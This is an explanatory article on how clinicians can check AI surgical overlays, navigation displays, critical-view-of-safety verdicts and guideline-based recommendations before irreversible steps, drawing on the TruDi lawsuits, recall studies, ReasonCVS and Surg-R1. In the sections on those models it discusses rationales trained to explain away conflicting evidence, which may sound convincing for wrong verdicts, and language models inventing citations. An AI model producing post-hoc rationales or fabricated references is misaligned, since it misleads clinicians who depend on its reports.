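# Checking AI outputs against anatomy and clinical guidelines before irreversible medical interventions

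## Irreversible interventions and the AI outputs used in them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give surgeons and other clinicians information during a treatment as well as before it. Some colour in an organ on the operating-room screen, some show where the tip of an instrument lies inside the head, and others recommend an operation or advise against one. A clinician who receives such an output shortly before cutting, drilling or irradiating has to decide whether to rely on it. One way is to check it against the patient's anatomy and the clinical guidelines that professional bodies publish for the condition, both of which are independent of the AI system. Developers often try to make this check easier by adding an explanation, meaning anything the system displays with an output to tell the clinician why the model gave it.

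Keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, a small sac under the liver that stores bile, illustrates the problem. The surgeon works through narrow tubes in the abdominal wall, guided by a camera, and has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel and must be left intact, runs close by. The two ducts can look alike when the abdomen is inflamed, and cutting the common bile duct by mistake is one of the worst errors a surgeon can make in this operation.

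### What makes a step irreversible

An irreversible step is a part of a treatment that permanently changes the body. Such a step can be planned. For example, surgeons cut the cystic duct when they remove a gallbladder, but they cause harm if they cut the wrong duct.

The degree of loss varies widely, and in the worst cases the tissue is gone or permanently changed. A surgeon who has cut through the common bile duct can sew its upper end to a loop of bowel so that bile drains again, but this only bypasses the damage, and the new join can narrow or become infected years later. Radiation is even less reversible, because no treatment can remove a dose once the spinal cord has received it. A misplaced screw in the spine is usually less serious. The surgeon can remove it and insert another at a better angle, but this requires a second operation and anaesthetic and leaves an extra hole in the vertebra.

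Whether the surgeon can remove a device is a poor test of whether the step is reversible, because the injury can remain after the device is out. A balloon that widens a sinus opening deflates in seconds, but if the surgeon damaged the carotid artery beside the sinus while placing it, removing the balloon does not help the part of the brain that the artery supplied. Similarly, removing the spinal screw does not repair a nerve root it has gone through.

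Most steps in an operation are easy to undo. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon inserts the camera, lifts the gallbladder, strips fat and fibrous tissue from around the duct and the artery, places clips, cuts between them, frees the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out. The surgeon can easily reverse a camera movement or a change in the pull on the gallbladder, and can even take off a clip, though it may have bruised the duct. A cut through the duct or artery is much harder to undo. A check on an AI output is therefore most useful after the surgeon has exposed the two structures and before cutting them, when doubt about the output can still change the result and a pause of a minute or two usually does little harm.

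The boundary between reversible and irreversible steps is not perfectly sharp. The hot instruments surgeons use for dissection can burn a duct before anyone cuts it, so an overlay that guides dissection needs checking earlier than a judgment about whether to cut. Every pause also harms a patient who is bleeding.

### Four kinds of output, and what to compare them with

An overlay is an outline or colour on the surgical image that marks where the model places a structure. In gallbladder removal, it might tint the cystic duct green. The surgeon can check the tint by following the tube to see whether it ends in the gallbladder, clearing away more fat, or injecting dye and taking an X-ray of the ducts. The X-ray is more useful than looking at the screen again because it is an independent check, meaning one that does not depend on the same image, data or assumption as the output.

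A navigation system displays the position of an instrument. The TruDi system, used in ear, nose and throat surgery, tracks a magnetic sensor in the instrument's tip and shows the tip in real time over a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation, according to a regulatory filing for one of its instruments reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. The surgeon can check the display by touching a landmark plainly visible through the endoscope, such as the front edge of one of the bony ridges in the nose, and seeing whether the marker on the scan is on the same spot. This takes seconds, but it covers only that spot, and the error may be larger deeper in the skull.

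Some systems report whether a safety criterion has been met. The best-known criterion in gallbladder surgery is the critical view of safety, three anatomical conditions that a surgeon should see met before dividing any duct or artery. Because the word "achieved" on a screen combines all three findings, the surgeon has to check the image for each condition separately.

The surgical image can't show whether a treatment recommendation is right. Suppose a system recommends removing a patient's inflamed gallbladder this week rather than in two months. The clinician can first check the patient's record to see whether the guideline's conditions are met, then compare the recommendation with the guideline's text. Clinicians usually have hours or days to check a recommendation, which they never have with an overlay.

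Several kinds of explanation can accompany these outputs. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of the input that, by some calculation, most influenced the output. A display of similar past cases shows the earlier images or patients that the system rates as closest to the present one. A rationale is the model's written explanation. A certainty score expresses the system's confidence but does not measure its accuracy. An overlay can also serve as an explanation when it appears beside a verdict. If the system derived the verdict "achieved" from the overlay's outlines, a surgeon who sees the label "cystic duct" on the wrong tube has a concrete reason to distrust that verdict.

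### How researchers score an outline

Researchers test an overlay by comparing it pixel by pixel with an outline an expert drew on the same image. Suppose the expert's outline of the cystic duct encloses 20 pixels, and the model marks 25 pixels as duct, 15 of them inside the outline.

Precision is the share of the pixels marked by the model that are correct, here 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the true structure that the model marked, 15/20 = 0.75. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that both outlines cover divided by the number that at least one covers, 15/(25 + 20 − 15) = 0.50. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two outlines' sizes, 30/45 = 0.67. IoU and Dice both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap), and each determines the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are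 equal, so a comparison of two systems has to use the same measure for both.

Two more outlines of the same 20-pixel duct, which is 2 pixels wide and 10 long, show what these numbers leave out.

| Model's outline | Pixels marked | Correct | Precision | Recall | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills over the edge | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Stops halfway along the duct | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
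| Right shape, one pixel to the side | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The spilling outline and the short one have the same IoU and Dice, but they would endanger a patient in different ways. The spilling outline is more dangerous when the colour marks tissue the surgeon means to cut, and the short one is more dangerous when it marks a duct to avoid, because half the duct is left uncoloured. Ten stray pixels are harmless on fat but not on the common bile duct, and none of the four measures captures this difference.

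Thin structures lose more IoU than large ones from the same error. Shifting the outline sideways by one pixel lowers the IoU to 0.33 for this duct, but only to 0.90 for a block of 20 by 20 pixels. A system can therefore make errors of the same size on the liver and on the cystic duct, which the surgeon is about to cut in gallbladder surgery, yet score far better on the liver.

### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

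A dispute over sinus surgery in the United States shows how hard it is to establish afterwards whether a wrong AI output caused an injury. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) carries the full Reuters investigation of the case. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi system. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

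TruDi had then been on the market for about three years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another reported case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

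Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a balloon procedure on her sinuses in June 2022 and alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of procedure with the same surgeon in May 2023. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014. Fernihough alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Both suits were still pending in February 2026.

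No known court ruling in either case determines what caused the strokes. A Texas appeals court considered Ralph's attempt to question Acclarent before suing. In *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Justice Walker (2024) recorded the three explanations Ralph wanted to investigate: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the device, particularly in its use of AI. Her lawyer told the trial court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The surgeon's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The appeals court did not rule on fault. It refused to allow the early questioning because Ralph had not shown why she needed it.

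The surgeon could have been surprised because the screen showed a wrong position or because he misjudged a correct one. Even a wrong position would not show that the machine learning was at fault, because the display also depends on the magnetic sensor and on how well the system has lined up the earlier scan with the patient's head, and either can go wrong in a navigation system without AI. Ralph's side holds that the AI helps tell the surgeon where he is, while Acclarent's public description mentions anatomy and paths. Someone would have to examine the device and its logs to settle this.

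The increase from eight reports to more than 100 does not by itself show that the AI caused harm. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the agency's page on its database of device reports, warns that such data alone cannot establish how often events occur or whether their rate has changed over time. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) Data Sources and Disclaimers* adds that submitting a report does not mean the device caused the event. Calculating a rate would require the number of operations, which is missing. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, so a ninefold growth in use would produce nearly all of the increase with no change in safety. Publicity can also raise the count, as can several reports of one incident. The reports are still a reason to investigate, because the AI may have caused harm.

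FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a recall that began in September 2023. It concerns one version of the software when surgeons use it with the TruDi Curette, a scraping instrument. CDPH, California's health department, put the number of affected units at 141 nationwide. Both lawsuits describe a balloon, so the recall is weak evidence for either.

### Recalls of AI devices in general

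A recall is more informative than a report because it means that a firm or the regulator judged that a product needed correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that enter the market by the same route, known as 510(k). This route requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require a prospective trial in people. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device as an event, so a few products with many recalls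 weigh heavily in the 43%. Most devices (96.6%) had no recall in their first year.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 43 recalls among 903 devices up to August 2024, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. They used a different device list and closing date from Lee and colleagues, which may explain the lower share. In both datasets, devices with less clinical evidence fared worse. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other device features, however, their estimates were too imprecise to show much about whether missing evidence causes recalls.

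The larger gap in their data is between products that combine software with hardware, as TruDi does (12.1%), and software alone (2.1%). Hardware has more ways to fail, so this gap doesn't measure how well the AI works. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most frequently reported problem was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), followed by faults in the software (11) and in the output (10).

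## Agreement with anatomy

A surgeon about to cut can compare the AI's output for that patient with the anatomy on the screen, whereas recall figures describe whole products over years of use. The output can agree with anatomy at three levels: the structures it names are present, it places them correctly, and the way they connect supports its conclusion.

An output can pass one level and fail the next. Suppose the camera shows the gallbladder, the cystic duct, the cystic artery and some fat. A system that lists the duct and the artery as present has named the right structures, but it fails on place if its overlay swaps their labels. Another system outlines all three structures correctly and reports that the critical view of safety has been achieved, while fat still covers half the space beside the duct. That verdict is unsupported, because another duct could lie under the fat.

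Overlap scores measure how well an outline matches a structure's position, but they show little about how that structure relates to the ones around it. An outline shifted one pixel to the side of a thin duct scores badly, yet a surgeon could still see which duct the model had outlined and where it ended. An outline with a far better score could miss the last few pixels, which show whether the duct enters the gallbladder or passes behind it.

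### The critical view of safety

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed 252 major injuries from keyhole gallbladder removals. In 153 of them (61%), the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, deliberately cut it and removed part of it with the gallbladder. Strasberg, in *A perspective on the critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, describes the critical view as a way of identifying two targets, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, before the surgeon can make this mistake.

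SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, from a society of American keyhole surgeons, lists the three conditions. The surgeon clears fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, which lies between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver. (The common hepatic duct carries bile from the liver and becomes the common bile duct where the cystic duct joins it.) The surgeon also separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver to expose the cystic plate, the tissue on which the gallbladder lies. Finally, the surgeon should see only two structures entering the gallbladder.

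Clearing the triangle matters because fat can hide a duct, and scar tissue can hold the gallbladder against the common bile duct so that the two look continuous. To check an output of "achieved", the surgeon looks for any tissue left in the triangle that could hide a tube. This is easier with the overlay switched off, because an uncoloured area may be either empty space or fat that the model has no label for.

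Separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver shows where each tube goes. A tube that belongs to the gallbladder ends there, while one that drains or supplies the liver continues past it. *Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Antonopoulou and Manatakis, 2022) describes this as the second step of a two-step identification. Clearing the triangle shows which tubes are probably the cystic duct and artery, and lifting the gallbladder off the liver confirms it. The surgeon can check the identification by turning the gallbladder over and looking from behind as well as from the front. SAGES calls the pair of images the doublet view. A model's verdict from a single front view is weak evidence that this condition is met.

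Checking that only two tubes enter the gallbladder lets the surgeon catch a mistake that has already begun. If the surgeon has isolated the common bile duct by mistake, the true cystic duct and the common hepatic duct should eventually appear as extra tubes. To check the model's output, the surgeon follows each tube to the gallbladder wall and looks for a third. Counting the outlines on the model's overlay is not enough, because the model may have failed to mark the extra tube.

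SAGES also suggests that the surgeon pause briefly before clipping or cutting any duct, to confirm the view from both sides. Guidelines advise surgeons on what to do when they can't achieve the view.

### How ReasonCVS reaches a verdict

Most earlier systems gave a verdict on each condition without showing intermediate steps. In *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, Xu, Luo and Chen (2026) built ReasonCVS, which breaks the judgment into parts a surgeon could inspect. It works on one image at a time, in four steps.

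1. A segmentation model, SAM-3, which the researchers adapted to surgical images, outlines each structure and instrument.
2. The system turns the outlines into a graph. Each structure becomes a node with a name, an outline and a certainty score, and each link between two nodes records how they lie relative to each other. A separate reference graph holds the structures and relations that a completed critical view should have.
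3. The system splits each of the three conditions into smaller requirements, or sub-criteria, each tied to one feature of the reference graph. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, assesses them one by one. It receives the image with numbered, coloured outlines, close-up crops and the graph. For every sub-criterion it returns yes or no, a certainty score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation.
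4. A language model, Qwen-3 32B, combines these answers, giving more weight to those with high certainty scores. It then writes a verdict on each condition and a rationale that cites the answers behind it.

The language model in the last step receives only the answers from the previous step, not the image. If the first step labels the wrong tube "cystic duct" and the vision-language model does not flag the error, no later step can correct it.

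Xu and colleagues trained and tested ReasonCVS on Endoscapes-CVS201, a public collection of 11,090 images labeled for each condition, including 493 that also have outlines. They report two main scores. The first, average precision, is calculated by ranking the test images by how strongly the system rates a condition as met, then averaging the precision at successive points down the ranking. ReasonCVS had a mean of 68.1% over the three conditions, compared with 64.3% for the best earlier system. The second, balanced accuracy, is the average of the system's accuracy on images where the condition is met and its accuracy on images where it is not. ReasonCVS scored 81.4%, and the best earlier system scored 74.8%. A system that always answered "not met" would score 50%.

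The gain varied across the three conditions. Average precision on clearing the triangle rose most, from 56.4% to 62.9%, but remained the lowest of the three. On the two-structures condition, an earlier system, LG-CVS, did slightly better (67.9% against 67.5%).

A system with a balanced accuracy of 81.4% can still give many false "met" verdicts when most images do not meet a condition. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images meet the condition and the system classifies 81.4% of each kind correctly. It would report "met" correctly for about 163 images and wrongly for about 149, so nearly half of its "met" verdicts would be false. If half of the images met the condition, about 19% of those verdicts would be false. A surgeon who asks for a verdict only after finishing the dissection is closer to the second situation.

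Xu and colleagues also ran an ablation, which tests a system with and without each of its parts to see what each one contributes.

| Version of ReasonCVS | Mean average precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added parts | 43.6% | 56.5% |
| With the graph | 54.2% | 64.8% |
| With the graph and sub-criteria | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| With the graph, sub-criteria and trained verdict model | 68.1% | 81.4% |

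Every part raised both scores, which is good evidence that a system can show intermediate steps without losing accuracy. But a surgeon cannot tell from this result whether the steps are correct.

### Can a surgeon check the reasoning?

Xu and colleagues claim that clinicians can trace every part of the verdict to observations they can inspect. This is largely true of the outlines, provided the surgeon can identify each tube. The answers to the sub-criteria are also specific enough to compare with what the screen shows.

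Nobody has measured how often those answers are right. The image collection has labels for the three conditions but none for the sub-criteria, so Xu and colleagues could score only the verdicts. A verdict may be correct only because two wrong answers cancelled out, and the published scores would not show this.

The way they trained the last step adds to the doubt. They gave a larger model, Gemini-3-pro, the answers to the sub-criteria and the correct verdict, and had it write a chain of reasoning from one to the other that accounted for any conflicting evidence. They then trained Qwen-3 to reproduce these rationales. Qwen-3 therefore learned only from examples that explained away any conflicting evidence in favour of a verdict known to be correct. In the operating room the correct verdict isn't known, and the model may write an equally smooth rationale for a wrong one.

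This training step raised mean average precision by 7.8 points, so the model learned something useful. But the training examples contained the correct verdicts as well as the rationales, and the ablation didn't include a model trained on the verdicts alone, so the improvement could have come from either.

In a small clinical test, one surgeon rated 30 rationales, ten for each condition, from 1 to 5 for clinical reasonableness, credibility and clarity. On clinical reasonableness, most scores for ReasonCVS were around 4 to 5, while the same language model without the special training scored around 1 to 2. This large difference suggests that the training made the rationales read more like a surgeon's reasoning. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 verdicts were wrong or whether the surgeon could identify the wrong ones, which is what matters before an irreversible step. The ratings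 show that the rationales are plausible to an expert, but not whether they match what actually produced the verdicts.

### Surg-R1 and the brain stimulation study

In *Surg-R1*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single vision-language model to write out its reasoning at three levels. The model first identifies instruments and tissues, then describes what each instrument is doing to which tissue, and finally draws conclusions about the whole scene, such as the stage of the operation or whether the critical view is complete. These levels roughly match the three kinds of anatomical agreement, so the results give some idea of where a model goes wrong.

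On CholecT50, a collection of gallbladder operations, Surg-R1 named the instrument correctly in 86.5% of cases, the action in 72.2% and the tissue in 57.5%. It got all three right in 51.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for GPT-5.1 and 8.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, both general-purpose models. When Surg-R1 identified the tissue correctly, it also got the instrument and action right about nine times in ten (51.7/57.5). Its main weakness was telling tissues apart, and confusing them is the error that can lead a surgeon to cut the wrong duct.

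Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy for the critical view, 92.5% at West China Hospital and 87.4% at Nanfang Hospital, and describe these figures as approaching expert level. They define the figures as accuracy on the three conditions together, but at Nanfang every model's figure equals the average of its accuracies on the separate conditions, so it seems to be the share of individual judgments that were correct. Surg-R1 scored 75.9% on its worst condition there, so it cannot have judged all three correctly in more than 75.9% of the images. The Nanfang test also looks very small, since every accuracy on a single condition is a multiple of 1/29, as it would be with 29 images.

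Accuracy can also look high when one answer is much more common than the other. For condition C1, four other models at West China all scored 84.34%, as they would if each gave the same answer to every image. Surg-R1 scored 84.82%. Its lead on C2 is much more convincing, with 97.1% against 85.0% for the next best model.

Surg-R1's rationales can be specific enough for a surgeon to confirm or reject by looking. In one published example, the model concluded that the surgeon had not yet detached the gallbladder from the liver because there was "no evident separation plane or window behind the gallbladder". But its training raises the same doubt as that of ReasonCVS. GPT-5.1 was given the correct answers when it wrote the first 41,000 or so examples, though it was told to derive them from the image. In later rounds, the researchers kept the model's own reasoning whenever its final answer matched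 the label, so they could have kept false descriptions of the anatomy that led to the right answer. Jiang and colleagues write that surgeons must formally validate the reasoning before anyone uses it in an operation.

Sciscenti, Agostini and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an Interpretable AI System for Localizing the SubThalamic Nucleus*, did compare explanations with experts' own markings, in a different kind of surgery called deep brain stimulation. The surgeon places an electrode in a small brain structure, often the subthalamic nucleus, and uses recordings of the brain's electrical activity to find it. Their model identifies recordings from the nucleus, and a heat map marks the parts of the recording that influenced the model most. The model distinguished these recordings from others with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

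Three neurologists with 27, 20 and 11 years of experience marked the recordings by hand. The highest overlap between heat map and markings was a Dice score of 0.77, with a spread of 0.11, or an IoU of about 0.63. This is a stronger test than asking clinicians whether an explanation seems reasonable, because the markings provide a definite standard for comparison. How good 0.77 is depends on how closely the neurologists agree with one another, since the heat map can hardly match all of them better than they match each other. The overlap measures whether the heat map highlights the relevant part of a signal, but gives no direct evidence of where the electrode is. The model could also misclassify a recording even when the heat map highlights the right stretch.

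### When a correct output looks wrong

Anatomy varies between patients, so a correct AI output may not match the textbook. Papagoras, Douridas and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomical Schemata Revealed by the Critical View of Safety Approach*, reviewed videos of 279 gallbladder removals in patients without marked inflammation. About 66% had one cystic duct and one cystic artery in the usual positions. In 42 patients (15%) the surgeons found a third structure, which was a second cystic artery in 36, a looping right hepatic artery in five and a stray right hepatic duct in one. In 24 patients the cystic artery took an unusual course, for example across the front of the duct.

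The stray duct is the most dangerous of these findings. It drained part of the liver and ran so close to the cystic duct that the surgeon had to dissect it away to protect it. The review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes such ducts among those that surgeons mistake for the cystic duct and cut. If an overlay had coloured this one as a hepatic duct, the label would have been correct, but a surgeon who expected the hepatic ducts to lie further away might have dismissed it as an error and cut the duct.

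A second cystic artery causes a milder problem. Three structures then enter the gallbladder, and the surgeon can safely divide all of them, but a system that applies the rule of two literally will report that the condition is not met. ReasonCVS may do this, since it compares each image with a reference graph of the expected structures. The surgeon loses only the time it takes to look again. In both situations, the right comparison is with the patient's own anatomy, and an output that conflicts with the typical arrangement is a reason to dissect further before deciding whether the system or the surgeon is wrong.

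### When a correct map leads to an unsafe conclusion

A completely accurate overlay can still lead to harm. SAGES lists a short cystic duct among the common variants. In a patient with this variant, the surgeon may meet all three conditions and the model may outline both structures perfectly, yet a clip in the usual place could pinch the common bile duct. The surgeon can tell from a correct "achieved" verdict which tube to cut, but not where to put the clip.

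Antonopoulou and Manatakis report a case that came close to serious harm, in a healthy 28-year-old man whose surgeon had done more than 200 of these operations. After the surgeon had cleared the triangle and partly lifted the gallbladder off the liver, only two structures appeared to enter the gallbladder, and all three conditions seemed to be met. During a pause before clipping, the team noticed that the "cystic artery" was unusually wide and seemed to continue into the liver. The surgeon left the main vessel alone and tied off its small branches to the gallbladder instead. The main vessel proved to be an aberrant hepatic artery that supplied part of the liver. The patient went home the next day.

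A model could have outlined that vessel exactly and counted two structures, as the surgeon did. The mistake was identifying it as the cystic artery, which ends in the gallbladder, when this vessel continued past it. A strict reading of the third condition might have exposed the mistake, but only if someone checked where each vessel ended as well as whether it touched the gallbladder. An AI system would therefore need a sub-criterion such as "the artery does not continue beyond the gallbladder", though a single image may not show whether this is true.

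### When surgeon and model make the same mistake

Any check by eye is hardest when the common bile duct looks like the cystic duct to everyone who sees the image. Way and colleagues had video of 13 operations in which the surgeon cut the common bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct, and they describe how the illusion arises. The lower end of the gallbladder sticks to the common bile duct and hides the cystic duct. When the team pulls on the gallbladder, the common bile duct becomes prominent and seems to run straight into it. *Anatomy relevant to cholecystectomy* adds that the usual way of pulling in keyhole surgery tends to flatten the triangle instead of opening it. Careful dissection then strengthens the illusion, because once the surgeon frees the duct from the tissue around it, the duct moves with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct would.

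The recordings did contain clues. In all 13, a viewer could see the supposed cystic duct pass behind the duodenum, the first part of the bowel, as the common bile duct does. The surgical clips did not span the duct. The upper part of the common hepatic duct came into view in eight operations, but in four of these the surgeon did not notice it. Across all 252 injuries, surgeons finished 188 operations (75%) without suspecting anything had gone wrong.

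Way and colleagues attribute 97% of the injuries to misperception and 3% to poor technical skill. The 97% depends partly on their definition of misperception, which includes any case in which a surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it was another, or injured an unseen duct believing it was a safe distance away. They also had video of only 22 of the operations, and they watched it knowing the outcomes, which makes clues easier to spot. The finding that most of these surgeons cut the duct they meant to cut is more secure than any precise percentage. It means that better technical skill would not have helped them.

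An AI explanation could easily fit this illusion. The overlay would colour the common bile duct as the cystic duct, and the rationale might be that the tube enters the lower end of the gallbladder. That accurately describes what appears on the screen, so a surgeon under the same illusion would find that the names, places and relations all agreed. In ReasonCVS, the wrong label from the first step would pass into the graph, and later answers about "the cystic duct" would be about the wrong tube.

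Agreement between surgeon and model adds much less safety here than it seems to. Way and colleagues put the rate of bile duct injury at about one in 1,000 operations, or ten such mistakes in 10,000. If the model mislabelled one duct in five and its errors were independent of the surgeon's, its label would match the surgeon's in two of those ten cases, but it would match in all ten if the same appearance misled both.

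It is unknown where real models fall between these extremes, because neither Xu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report a test on recordings of injuries. There are reasons to expect either result. A model has no stake in a decision it made ten minutes earlier, and it might flag a duct that is too wide or that runs behind the duodenum. But it is trained mostly on ordinary operations, in which a tube that seems to run straight into the gallbladder is nearly always the cystic duct.

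The surgeon's earlier decision matters because of confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgment already made. Stewart and Way, in *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, later examined 280 injuries to see how this bias keeps surgeons from noticing the damage during the operation. In the earlier series, surgeons had seen an extra tube or a bile leak in 88 operations and misread the anatomy in 33 of them, often by dismissing the tube as an "accessory" duct. Papagoras and colleagues found one stray right hepatic duct and no double cystic duct in 279 patients. An unexpected duct is therefore a reason to suspect the first identification before assuming a rare variant. An overlay that still showed the label "cystic duct" at that moment would encourage the surgeon to trust the first identification.

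Completing the critical view should break the illusion in many cases, because the surgeon has to open the space between the gallbladder and the common bile duct. Dr Brunt, a surgeon quoted in a 2025 article by the American College of Surgeons, says that videos of these injuries look very similar and that the surgeons in them had not obtained the critical view. This fits the recordings that Way and colleagues studied, in which the dissection began below the triangle. However, *When Critical View of Safety Fails*, a review of difficult operations, finds no strong evidence that the method is better than other ways of identifying the ducts, and SAGES expects that definitive comparisons will probably never be done because the injuries are too rare. An independent check such as an X-ray of the ducts can also break the illusion, although surgeons in the 2003 series misread most of the routine X-rays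 that showed an injury.

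## Agreement with clinical guidelines

A surgeon can't tell from the anatomy on the screen whether an X-ray of the ducts is worth taking, or what to do if the ducts are still unclear afterwards. Surgeons consult clinical guidelines for this, in which panels of specialists review the published evidence and recommend what to do for defined groups of patients. Language models now produce fluent answers to the same questions, often citing a guideline. To check such an answer, a clinician needs to know the parts of a recommendation, because an answer can get most of them right and still be misleading.

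### The parts of a recommendation

Five surgical societies produced the main guideline on avoiding bile duct injury, *Safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline* (2020). Brunt, Deziel and colleagues reviewed the literature on 18 questions and put their recommendations to 25 experts. They reached consensus, defined as more than 80% agreement, on 17 of the questions. One recommendation concerns imaging the bile ducts during the operation.

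| Part | Recommendation on imaging the ducts |
|---|---|
| Patients | People having keyhole gallbladder removal |
| Condition | The surgeon is unsure of the duct anatomy or suspects an injury |
| Action | Image the ducts during the operation, preferably by X-ray |
| Strength | Strong |
| Evidence | Very low certainty |
| Exceptions | A surgeon trained in ultrasound may use it instead |
| Date | Expert meeting in October 2018, publication in 2020 |

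The strength of a recommendation is how firmly the panel advises the action, which is different from certainty (how far the panel trusts the studies behind it). The panel wrote "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weaker ones, and it labelled advice "expert opinion" where the studies could not support a recommendation. Most of its advice is either a "we suggest" recommendation or expert opinion.

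The imaging recommendation is strong although the evidence is poor. In 14 studies covering about 2.5 million operations, the odds of a duct injury were about a fifth lower when surgeons took the X-ray, but after adjustment for risk the result was also compatible with no effect. The panel made the recommendation strong because an unnoticed injury can threaten the patient's life. A model that reports the X-ray as "proven to prevent injury" overstates the evidence, even if it gives the correct action and strength of recommendation.

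### Conclusions and reasons

An AI output's conclusion agrees with a guideline when the current version, including its conditions and exceptions, supports the recommended action for that patient. Its rationale also agrees only if it derives the action from the facts about the patient that the guideline's advice depends on.

A model's conclusion can agree with a guideline even when its rationale is wrong. Suppose a surgeon can't tell which duct is which in a patient who has never had acute inflammation of the gallbladder (acute cholecystitis), and a model recommends an X-ray "because of her previous acute cholecystitis". The conclusion agrees with the guideline's strong recommendation, but the reason is false for this patient. The X-ray does her no harm, but the mistake still matters because the model may have misread the record or mixed up two patients, and its next recommendation could rest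 on the same error. A rationale can also state every condition correctly and still lead to the wrong action.

Whether the written reasons are the ones that produced the answer is a separate matter, and no comparison with a guideline can settle it.

### Five questions to ask in order

1. Does the cited passage exist? Language models can invent references. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, recalls the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for filing citations from a language model that they could not verify. A link that opens at the passage settles this in seconds. A rationale that only names the guideline doesn't.
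2. Is it the current version? The linked page usually carries a date, but an old page may not mention that a newer one exists. The clinician has to look at the issuing society's own list, such as the dated one that SAGES keeps on its website.
3. Does the wording support the model's claim? This takes both a rationale, which states the claim, and a link, which gives the wording to compare it with. Likely slips are a dropped condition and a "suggest" that has become a "must".
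4. Does this patient fall under it? The link shows which patients the passage covers. A rationale helps if it lists the facts about the patient that the model used, because the clinician can compare them with the record and with the patient. Neither will reveal a fact that nobody wrote down.
5. Does the action follow? A rationale can show the step from the condition to the action. The linked text may also show other actions that the guideline permits and the rationale left out.

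Checking that the cited guideline passage exists before checking whether the patient fits it saves time. If any check fails, the citation doesn't support the recommendation, but the recommendation may still be right for other reasons.

Checking an output against a guideline includes checking that the guideline is current. Brunt and colleagues (2020) made no recommendation on X-rays in planned operations on patients without acute inflammation. SAGES has since published a guideline on imaging the ducts. Lyons (2026) reports in *New Guideline on Cholangiography During Cholecystectomy Is Released by SAGES* that it suggests the X-ray as a routine part of every keyhole gallbladder removal. The advice is conditional, and surgeons can decide case by case when blood tests are normal, the critical view is clear and nothing else calls for an X-ray. An output that advises the X-ray for everyone therefore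 goes beyond the 2020 text but agrees with the newer one. The society's website also carries a separate review, *Clinical spotlight review intraoperative cholangiography* by Hope, Fanelli and colleagues, so a working link to a genuine SAGES page does not guarantee that the advice is the latest.

Cancer guidelines can change even faster. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, studied patients whose cases came up between January 2025 and January 2026. Their sources include three versions of the German stomach cancer guideline, dated August 2019, May 2025 and October 2025, and they assessed each case against the version in force on the day of the decision.

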